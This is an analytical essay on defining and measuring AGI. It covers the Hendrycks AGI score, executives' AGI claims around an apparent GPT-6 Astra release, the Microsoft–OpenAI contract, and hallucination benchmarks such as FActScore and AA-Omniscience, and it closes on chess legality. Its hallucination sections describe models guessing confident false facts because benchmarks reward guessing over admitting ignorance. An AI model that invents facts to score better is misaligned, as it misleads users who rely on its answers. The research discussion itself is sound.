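| Seeing, and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speaking | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

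Neither model can store long-term memories. The tests check whether a model can recall, a day later, things like the name of someone it met or the ending of a user's draft novel. Bubeck withheld the capital letters from GPT-4 because it lacked this ability. Users often work around the lack of memory by putting everything relevant into one very long prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning using a strength to make up for a weakness, and say it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

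GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Long-term memory and speed contributed none. Both models scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which the framework counts as part of retrieving memories. One sample question for this skill asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought there.

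Only four of the 100 points depend on not making things up. A model that constantly invented facts but did everything else perfectly would score 96, which is strange in a framework that Marcus helped write. It still wouldn't be AGI by this definition, which requires all 100 points.

The total also depends on the weights. In general,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i \, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the available points that the model earns for ability $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that ability. Here every weight is one tenth. Other choices give quite different totals:

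| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten equal | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count double | 35% | 66% |
| Working memory and both kinds of long-term memory count double | 25% | 50% |
| Images, sound and speed left out | 34% | 63% |
| Geometric mean: the ten shares multiplied, then the tenth root | 0% | 0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead. They write that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten results.

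However, the weights don't affect whether GPT-5 is AGI, because a model that can't store memories falls short of 100% as long as that ability has any weight at all. They only change how far away AGI seems, and that distance is hard to interpret. Giving GPT-5 a perfect long-term memory would raise its score to 67%, but the table doesn't show whether that would take a month or twenty years.

A deeper objection is that psychologists found the ten abilities by studying how people differ from one another, and a machine's strengths and weaknesses needn't fall into the same groups. Morris and colleagues had warned that many tests of human intelligence might not measure what they are meant to in a computer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the framework highly for specifying exactly whom it compares machines with. But it points out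 that only the psychological theory is independent of the debate about AI. The adaptation of the tests, the weights and the pass mark were discretionary choices. The comparison also finds the definition unclear on whether a system that waits for a prompt can qualify.

A score of 100% is above the ordinary human level. Hendrycks and colleagues say it describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. A deaf professor has general intelligence but would lose most of the points for sound. Chen and colleagues would also object to the points for speed, since they don't require an intelligence to be fast.

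In August 2026 the official website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The framework therefore has no official score for any 2026 model, and anyone who cites 57% as the present state of AI is citing a 2025 model's score. Other people can work out their own scores, because the tests are mostly task descriptions with some examples and can be marked by hand, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals.

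### Whether AGI is a good target

Some critics would abandon the measurement altogether. The AI Now Institute, a research group sharply critical of the AI industry, argues that companies use the idea of AGI mainly to attract investment and discourage regulation. In its view, AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and another of the 33 researchers behind the AGI score. Schmidt dismissed worries about AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people weren't set up to solve climate change together anyway.

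Companies can profit from a term that has a clear and useful meaning, so this argument justifies checking their claims but not dropping the term. The institute's complaint about measurement is more relevant here. It cites Weidinger, Raji and other researchers, who wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation focused too much on "coarse-grained claims of general intelligence" and too little on how systems perform in real use. The institute adds that tests with grand names, such as Humanity's Last Exam, mostly contain questions with one clear answer, which are a poor guide to whether a model could find a cure for cancer.

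Morris and colleagues admit that no test could include everything a person might do, so a "general" benchmark is always a sample chosen by its designers. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes would learn more by trying it on a few hundred notes than by reading its AGI score.

A general score can still help the hospital choose which models to try, if models that do well on some tasks usually do well on others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many abilities of AI systems closely track the amount of computing used to train them. This suggests that abilities overlap a good deal, although the zeros in Hendrycks and colleagues' own table show that the overlap has limits.

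The institute also reports a more fundamental objection from scholars including the linguist Emily Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell, who reject the basis of claims to AGI. According to the institute, they hold that models can't create anything and only compress and remix what people have already made. Farrell writes that models can "never be intelligent in the way that humans, or even bumble-bees" are. If they are right, a score of 57% is a category mistake, because a system that only remixes isn't partway to intelligence. But the objection doesn't let us predict which tasks a model will fail. People also make a lot out of existing material, so to make the claim testable, critics would have to name something that no amount of remixing can produce.

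### What executives said in 2025

The institute complains that AI firms are always announcing that AGI is near, but its examples from 2025 include no claim that AGI already existed. In January a Forbes headline quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying "We Know How To Build AGI", which does not mean that OpenAI had built it. In March CNBC reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AI that could match humans at any task in five to ten years. Matching humans at any task is a very high standard, higher than the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, so the two men may have disagreed more about the meaning of AGI than about the technology.

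### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than Altman had. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he called Astra a "generational leap" at a briefing for journalists, which he ended with the words quoted in the title. He said people might eventually see Astra as the arrival of AGI. Asked whether it was, he answered, "I think it might be about this model." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

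Brockman's remarks vary a lot in strength. "Might be about this model" is a guess, his statement of personal belief is a claim, and in the closing line he treats that claim as true. Journalists put the closing line in the headline. Altman had dismissed his 2023 announcement as a joke, but Brockman was speaking to reporters at a product launch and presumably meant what he said.

Axios doesn't report which definition he had in mind. To meet the charter's definition, Astra would have to be highly autonomous and do most economically valuable work better than people. The demonstrations were impressive, but they didn't test that. In a video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. OpenAI said Astra could lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return, and that it had helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.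 These tasks are wide-ranging, like those listed in the Noema essay. Axios cautioned that nobody yet knew how well Astra would do such work in the real world without critical errors.

OpenAI made another announcement about Astra that week that was more careful than Brockman's remark about AGI, which named no threshold and led to no restrictions. It classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance from a person. Because of this classification, OpenAI slowed the release to run more safety tests and restricted the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

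The main outside evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Human parity on one benchmark is a much smaller claim than human parity in general.

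Many news reports compared Astra's score of 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two had played under different conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra's setup let it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Under the conditions Sol had faced, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far higher than Sol's score. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had also made the unfair comparison.

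ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had stated when it launched the test that a perfect result would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing Astra's score.

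It also had a good reason. ARC Prize reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn everything people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns, but only in games with fixed rules and a definite goal, which the foundation says don't represent the complexity of the real world. So the results are good evidence that Astra learns efficiently, but much weaker evidence that it could learn everything people can. They also reveal little about whether Astra meets Marcus's 2022 definition, which requires a system to be as reliable as people are, because nobody can infer from puzzle games how often it would get a tax return wrong.

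Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* collected similar objections from experts. One questioned OpenAI's looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans OpenAI meant, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory. The question about tools and memory matters in practice for Astra, because a change in how the model kept its reasoning had moved its score by 37 points.

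### The contract with Microsoft

For some years, whether OpenAI had reached AGI was also a commercial question, because Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to last only until then. The two companies reportedly agreed to define AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits. This definition gives a clear answer but has little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has also generated billions without being generally intelligent.

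In October 2025 the companies changed the terms. According to Microsoft (2025), it kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, and OpenAI could still offer its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models, only through Microsoft's Azure cloud. But OpenAI could no longer decide by itself that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The change made sense for Microsoft, since OpenAI was not a neutral judge and stood to gain its freedom from a declaration.

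The new terms also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. According to Willison's history of the clause, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

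Two months later they amended the agreement again. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that since 27 April OpenAI has been allowed to offer all its services through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains its main cloud partner, and new products still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft can't or won't support them. OpenAI thus negotiated the freedom that the contract had once tied to AGI. When it released Astra in September, OpenAI announced that the model would be available through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's.

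Microsoft therefore had far less at stake in Brockman's remark than it would have had a year earlier. The October terms also required a declaration by the company and a panel's agreement, not a personal belief. The contract is still a useful example for anyone who thinks AGI is purely a matter of degree, because the two companies needed a yes or no answer and their only ways of getting one were a financial threshold and a panel of judges.

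### The survey of AI researchers

Sceptics can cite a survey to counter the executives. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published it in March 2025 in a report on the future of the field. The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds worked mainly at universities, 19% did research in companies, and about a fifth of all respondents were students.

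Researchers were asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in producing AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Scaling up means using more data, more computing power and larger networks. The question did not cover whether AGI was anywhere near or whether the existing models were already AGI. Those researchers may well have thought the answer to either was no, but people sometimes cite the result as if three quarters of researchers had said so.

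The survey question was whether a particular method will work, which presupposes that AGI has not arrived. Peter Norvig, who contributed to the report's chapter on AGI, had argued in 2023 that it had, and anyone who agreed with him would have found the question hard to answer. A researcher who thinks that scaling will fail but that a new method will produce AGI next year could also be among the 76%. The answers also depend on which definition each respondent had in mind. Someone who thinks of AGI as a Competent system, in the sense of Morris and colleagues, may be more optimistic than someone who thinks of the definition in OpenAI's charter.

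The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. The survey took place in early 2025, when reasoning models were new. OpenAI has since built Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, which seems like scaling. But it also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training for the first time, and the survey's respondents might have called that a new approach.

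The 76% may also be based on considerably fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer detailed questions about. Only slightly more than 55% chose reasoning, and the share who chose AGI may have been similar.

The survey offers some evidence on the Noema essay's claim that many experts deny AGI because they are committed to a rival theory of AI. Of those who answered the question, 62% said at least half of a system would have to use symbolic methods for it to reason at a human level. So the theory that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig blamed was popular among researchers, though that doesn't show it is wrong. Many respondents may not have cared much about when AGI arrives. According to a summary of the results in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% thought it more important to design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to pursue AGI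 directly.

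## Can the models write a true biography?

Anyone can check a short biography against an encyclopedia, which is not possible with a declaration of AGI. Marcus and Davis complained in 2023 that the models made things up when they wrote biographies. This was a good choice of task because a biography consists mostly of statements that are either true or false, such as a date of birth or the name of a university. Readers also expect a biography to include a birthplace, an education, a career and some honours, and a model tends to fill in all of these even for people its training text hardly mentions, including many who have an encyclopedia entry.

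The models then fill in something plausible from general patterns. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes fact-checkers built on language models that accepted the statement that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Wikipedia calls him Canadian, and the checkers had apparently relied on his name.

### Scoring one fact at a time

Min and colleagues published the best measurement from the months before the Noema essay. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, who varied in fame and came from different parts of the world, and prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" and each person's name. Human annotators, starting from a language model's draft, split every biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Freelance fact-checkers then compared each fact with the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or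 irrelevant.

They split the text this finely because whole sentences are too coarse. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score of one biography $y$ is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and the score of a model is the average over its biographies:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

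$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\right]$$

- $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in the biography, and $|A_y|$ is how many there are.
- $C$ is the source that the checkers trust, here Wikipedia.
- $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if $C$ supports the fact $a$ and 0 otherwise.
- $M_x$ is what the model $M$ writes in answer to the request $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

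Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist: "Ingrid Tollan was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1902. She studied in Oslo, wrote a guide to mosses and won the Linnean Medal, a prize for biologists."

| Atomic fact | What the checker finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tollan was Norwegian | Her page agrees | Supported |
| She was a botanist | Her page agrees | Supported |
| She was born in Bergen | Her page agrees | Supported |
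| She was born in 1902 | Her page gives 1904 | Not supported |
| She studied in Oslo | Her page agrees | Supported |
| She wrote a guide to mosses | True, but Wikipedia doesn't mention it | Not supported |
| She won the Linnean Medal | She never did | Not supported |
| The Linnean Medal is a prize for biologists | True, but it only matters if she won it | Irrelevant |

Wikipedia supports four of the eight facts, so the biography scores 50%. A birth date that is wrong by two years lowers the score as much as an invented medal. So does the guide to mosses, which she did write but Wikipedia doesn't mention. To check how often unsupported facts are true, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 that ChatGPT had stated about little-known people. Three were true, so the scores are slightly too low.

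Refusals can raise a score because they are left out of the average. If the same model gets 9 facts out of 10 right for a famous person and says it has no information about a third person, its FActScore is 70%, the average of 50% for Tollan and 90% for the famous person. If it had also refused to write about Tollan, it would have scored 90%. Omissions also don't lower the score. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting refusals and the number of facts alongside the score, and the table below includes both.

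### The scores in 2023

The researchers tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. The first two were OpenAI models that generated text without a search engine, while PerplexityAI combined a language model with one.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | No | No | Yes |
| Requests answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26 | 35 | 41 |
| Supported (the FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
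| Not supported | 43% | 32% | 12% |
| Irrelevant | 14% | 10% | 16% |

The average biography by ChatGPT thus contained about 11 unsupported statements. Most of its irrelevant facts, like the one about the medal, only elaborated on something unsupported. Marcus and Davis were right about this.

PerplexityAI's score is surprisingly low for a system that could have copied the right Wikipedia page. It lost more points for irrelevant facts than for unsupported ones, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Some of its errors were small changes to a true statement. According to Wikipedia, the baseball player Eric Hacker was once the International League's Pitcher of the Week, but PerplexityAI's biography changed this to Pitcher of the Year. Its citations didn't help in spotting such errors, because 36% of supported sentences and 38% of unsupported ones had a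 citation.

ChatGPT's average also combines very different scores, from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least. Even at 80%, a biography of 35 facts contains seven that Wikipedia doesn't support or that don't belong in the biography. At 16%, most readers would be better off with no biography. PerplexityAI's accuracy also fell by half for the people mentioned least, so search as it worked in 2023 did not solve the problem. All three systems did worse towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because the facts that usually come first, such as nationality and profession, are also the ones other texts mention most often, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

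GPT-4 was the best model when the Noema essay appeared. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues used an automatic checker to assess what GPT-4 and eleven other models wrote about 500 new people. The best versions of the checker came within two percentage points of the human score on the three systems that people had already checked. GPT-4 was about as accurate per fact as ChatGPT, but it refused less often and wrote 61 facts per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37. At the same error rate, the longer text contains about two thirds more mistakes.

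### Why the models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, take their examples from the life of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, which dates from 2001:

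- GPT-4o named a thesis on "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002.
- DeepSeek named one on "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005.
- Llama named one on "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007.

All three titles are wrong, but they sound plausible for a researcher in his field, as one would expect of guesses based on patterns.

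Kalai and colleagues explain such guesses in two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can spell words it has rarely seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so even a million of them wouldn't help a model work out another, and it can only guess a birthday that wasn't in its training data.

How often the model has to guess a birthday depends on how many birthdays were missing from its training text, and a method devised by Alan Turing can estimate this. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones she has caught of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species new to her is about 20%. Many species caught once suggest many not caught at all. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we can expect the model to be wrong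 on at least about 20% of birthdays. The errors come from birthdays missing from the text, and the model may have memorised those that appeared once.

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, here with the number for birthdays filled in:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

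- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's answers that are false. "I don't know" doesn't count as false.
- $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once.
- 364 is the number of wrong birthdays available for each person.
- $N$ is the number of training examples.
- $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies.

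With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second and third terms lower the bound by about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The model's error rate must then be at least 18% minus $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after the first stage, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

They also have a more general result, which covers facts with patterns too. A model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate at the easier task of judging whether statements are valid, when half of those statements are true and half are false. On birthdays it has never seen, the model can judge no better than chance, which is wrong half the time, so nearly everything it writes about them will be false.

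Even so, a finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never do so. The proof also assumes that the training text is free of errors, and errors in real training text would make hallucination worse. *Innovation*, a 2026 follow-up to an earlier version of the theory, notes that the earlier version does not define truth apart from the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. Tollan's guide to mosses would also count as a hallucination by that standard.

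### What tests reward

Developers could teach the model to admit ignorance in the second stage of training. Models still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. The researchers looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score that response below a passable answer with invented facts.

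They propose telling the model how sure it has to be. The instructions would set a threshold $t$, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and take off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. Suppose the threshold is 90%, so that a mistake costs 9 points, and the model is 60% sure of a birthday. Answering would earn it 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, so it should say it doesn't know. On an ordinary test the same guess is worth 0.6 points. Some examinations for people, including older versions of the American SAT, also took off points for wrong answers. Nature published a version of this work in May 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes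 hallucinations*, which calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

The argument about incentives is convincing but incomplete. Public leaderboards may give developers a reason to reward guessing, but developers still decide what to reward in training. Three of the argument's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes that decision for its own models.

The proposal also works only if a model can estimate how likely its own answers are to be right. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after the second. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge from memory the claims in biographies it had written, it marked about 90% of them as true, while human checkers had marked only 58% as true.

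### Questions about people since 2023

OpenAI's PersonQA test asks models questions about people and checks their answers against publicly available facts. It measures both accuracy and how often a model is wrong when it tries to answer (alby13, 2025, *OpenAI's New o3 and o4-mini Models Show Mixed Results on Hallucination Tests*). Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports that the newer models hallucinated more often in April 2025, with rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, compared with 16% for o3's predecessor, o1.

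All three are reasoning models. Training models to reason had greatly improved their multiplication but did very little here, and the theory helps to explain why. A model can calculate a product by writing out partial results, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday step by step.

Four months later GPT-5 did much better on biographies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes error rates on FActScore with web browsing off and on. The last two columns are calculated for a biography of 40 facts, using the earlier arithmetic of repeated steps and assuming that errors are independent.

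| Model | Errors per fact, from memory | Errors per fact, with search | Error-free biographies, from memory | Error-free biographies, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 3.7% | 1.0% | 22% | 67% |
| GPT-5 (thinking, nano) | 7.8% | 2.1% | 4% | 43% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | under 0.1% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | under 0.1% | 12% |

The gain from search supports the idea that the models mostly lacked the facts. OpenAI also tested long answers that explain concepts. From memory, every model made at least three times as many errors in biographies as in these explanations. For o3, the error rates were 24.2% and 5.9%. With search, the difference was much smaller, 5.7% versus 4.5%.

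These rates are not directly comparable with the 2023 scores because OpenAI may have used different people, checkers or rules about irrelevant facts. Readers should also be cautious because GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning, had an error rate of only 5.6% from memory, less than a quarter of o3's. Perhaps it declined to write about obscure people more often or wrote shorter biographies, which would raise its FActScore, but the chart doesn't show refusals or length.

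An error rate of 1% is also difficult to measure. When Min and colleagues gave two fact-checkers the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts. Sometimes they disagreed about what a word meant. For example, Wikipedia's page on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but he commercialized the metal detector he is known for and did not invent it. With so much room for judgement, a change of grader could easily double a rate of 1%.

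### One claim or a whole answer

For ordinary conversations OpenAI has published errors per claim as well as per answer. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports these figures for its reasoning models, as marked by an AI grader with access to the web:

| Model | Claims that are wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
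| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The headline figure for GPT-5.2 can thus be 0.8% or 5.8%, and the second leaves out minor errors. Figures also vary with the version and the prompts. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reported at the launch of GPT-5 that 9.6% of its claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 figure is nearly nine times the rate for GPT-5 Thinking in this table.

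The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses replayed conversations instead of PersonQA. Users had reported a factual error in each original conversation, and OpenAI counted the new answers that contained any error. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. Because the conversations were chosen for their errors, they are useful for comparing the two models but, as OpenAI says, can't show how often either is wrong in normal use. They also don't show how well Astra would write about a minor botanist.

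*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, a 2026 paper on statistical methods, uses biographies of 524 computer scientists written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It tests them in the opposite direction from FActScore, starting with facts that other researchers had already collected about each person and checking whether the biography is consistent with them. This would catch a wrong university, but it could miss an invented medal if none of the collected facts concerned medals.

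A model that uses search must still report correctly what it finds. The company Vectara measures how often models misreport a text they have been given. According to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, the rate was 1.8% for GPT-4 and 1.4% for GPT-5. These rates suggest that even GPT-4 could keep fairly close to a source, and that its trouble with biographies came largely from writing without one. Vectara has an interest in that conclusion because it sells software that supplies models with documents.

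### Wrong answers and refusals

Marcus wanted a machine that declines tasks it can't do. In a biography, that means leaving out a date or saying that it isn't sure. FActScore excludes complete refusals, so it can't show whether a model refuses in the right cases, but tests with short questions can.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 got 46% right and 49% wrong, leaving only about 5% unanswered. After an update in October, it got 44% right and 52% wrong. The smaller reasoning version seems to have left more questions unanswered. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports that it gave false answers to about 26% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the older o4-mini. A model that small is unlikely to have learned enough extra facts to explain the difference.

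The most useful current test is AA-Omniscience, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has used about 6,000 questions in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. The paper introducing it, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that a test should measure both what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so refusals don't lower it. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right. This rate is easy to misread, because a model that knows a lot can have a very high one.

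GPT-5.5 did in spring 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that it had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It was therefore wrong on 86% of the other 43%, or 37% of all questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the version of October 2026, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These two numbers fix the rest, apart from rounding:

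| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

The two models knew about the same amount, but Gemini gave about one eighth as many wrong answers. The October questions were harder, because Artificial Analysis had removed those that most models could answer, so if anything the comparison favours GPT-5.5. The results show that a model can learn to decline more questions without knowing less. Gemini 4 Argon, from the same family, had a hallucination rate of 4%. But it can't have got more than 48% of the questions right, or it would have been among the top three on net score.

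Anthropic's models show some of the same caution. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, describes a test of Claude Mythos Preview on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly, the lowest share of any model tested, and tended to say that it was unsure.

This caution does not yet extend to every kind of request. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, reports that models asked for references to medical papers declined only 1.7% of the time. A reference is like a line in a biography, since it has a fixed form and details that follow no pattern. The five models released in 2026 invented 35.3% of their references and got every detail right in just 31.8%. Across all 26 models, the share of invented references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Agüera y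 Arcas and Norvig conceded in 2023 that models invented scholarly citations, and the problem was still common three years later.

### How accurate are people?

Min and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested were much less factual than humans. But they checked the human biographies against Wikipedia, and those biographies came from DBpedia, which takes its texts from Wikipedia, so a high score was almost guaranteed. The score shows that the checker recognised supported facts, but it shows very little about how accurately people write.

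No published study appears to have asked people to write biographies from memory, or with a library and a deadline, and scored the results as Min and colleagues scored ChatGPT's. Marcus wrote in 2023 that people can write summaries without hallucination, but he offered no measurement. Professional writers do make mistakes of this kind, such as the Life journalist who called Alan Turing "Ronald" in 1970, but one example doesn't show how often they do. Chen and colleagues use the defence that people also misremember things, but without a human error rate we can't weigh it for this task.

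If people took the test from memory, most would probably recognize only a few of the 183 names and say they didn't know the others. FActScore would leave those answers out and score only the few short, vague biographies that remained. People might well score higher than ChatGPT but be able to write far fewer biographies. Any advantage would come mainly from recognizing the limits of their knowledge, an ability that newer tests such as AA-Omniscience measure in models.

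A fair comparison with a professional biographer would give both the writer and the model access to sources and set a time limit, because a writer with two days for a page can check more than one with ten minutes. The 1% for GPT-5 with search is probably the closest existing figure for the model, but nobody knows what the writer would score.

### What this does to the 2023 claim

In 2023, ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people were mostly wrong, and those of famous people contained several mistakes each. Acceptable biographies were therefore rare, which clearly refuted the claim that models do acceptable work on nearly every attempt. This also counted against the weaker claim of breadth. That claim allows for exceptions, but biography is hard to treat as an exception because the models had the same weakness in factual prose and question answering generally. If the claim is that models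 match skilled people, the models of 2023 very probably failed that test too, since no editor would keep a writer who got a third of the facts wrong, but nobody had measured how often skilled writers made mistakes.

Biography is no longer much of an argument against the models' breadth. A leading model with search, which the Noema claim allows, can write a usable short biography of most people who have left some trace online. Without search, the biography's accuracy depends on how well known the person is and whether the model refrains from guessing.

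The evidence is still relevant to reliability. If one fact in a hundred were wrong and errors were independent, about a third of 40-fact biographies would contain at least one error. Readers couldn't easily find it, because a wrong date looks like a correct one.

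## Can the models play legal chess?

Marcus and Davis also listed the rules of chess among the things the models could not follow reliably. Chess is a cleaner test of that complaint than biography, because a simple program can detect every illegal move.

### Legal moves and good moves

Following the rules takes no talent for chess, but a player has to know where every piece stands. If a black rook on e8 faces the white king on e1, and a white knight on e4 is the only piece between them, the knight is pinned. It can't move, because any move would expose the king. If the king is already in check, only moves that end the check are legal. Castling, in which the king and a rook move together, is legal only if neither has moved, so two boards that look identical can allow different moves.

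A randomly guessed chess move is rarely legal. Chess programs write a move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it goes to, such as e2e4. There are 64 × 63 = 4,032 such pairs of squares, and only 20 of them are legal moves at the start of a game, or about one in 200.

In a game posted by a forum user, GPT-4 played Black against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and made 24 legal moves. White then captured a rook on d8 with check. Black had four legal replies, which were to move the king to h7 or to block the check with the bishop, the queen or the knight. GPT-4 suggested three moves, all illegal, mostly because it was wrong about where the king and rooks were.

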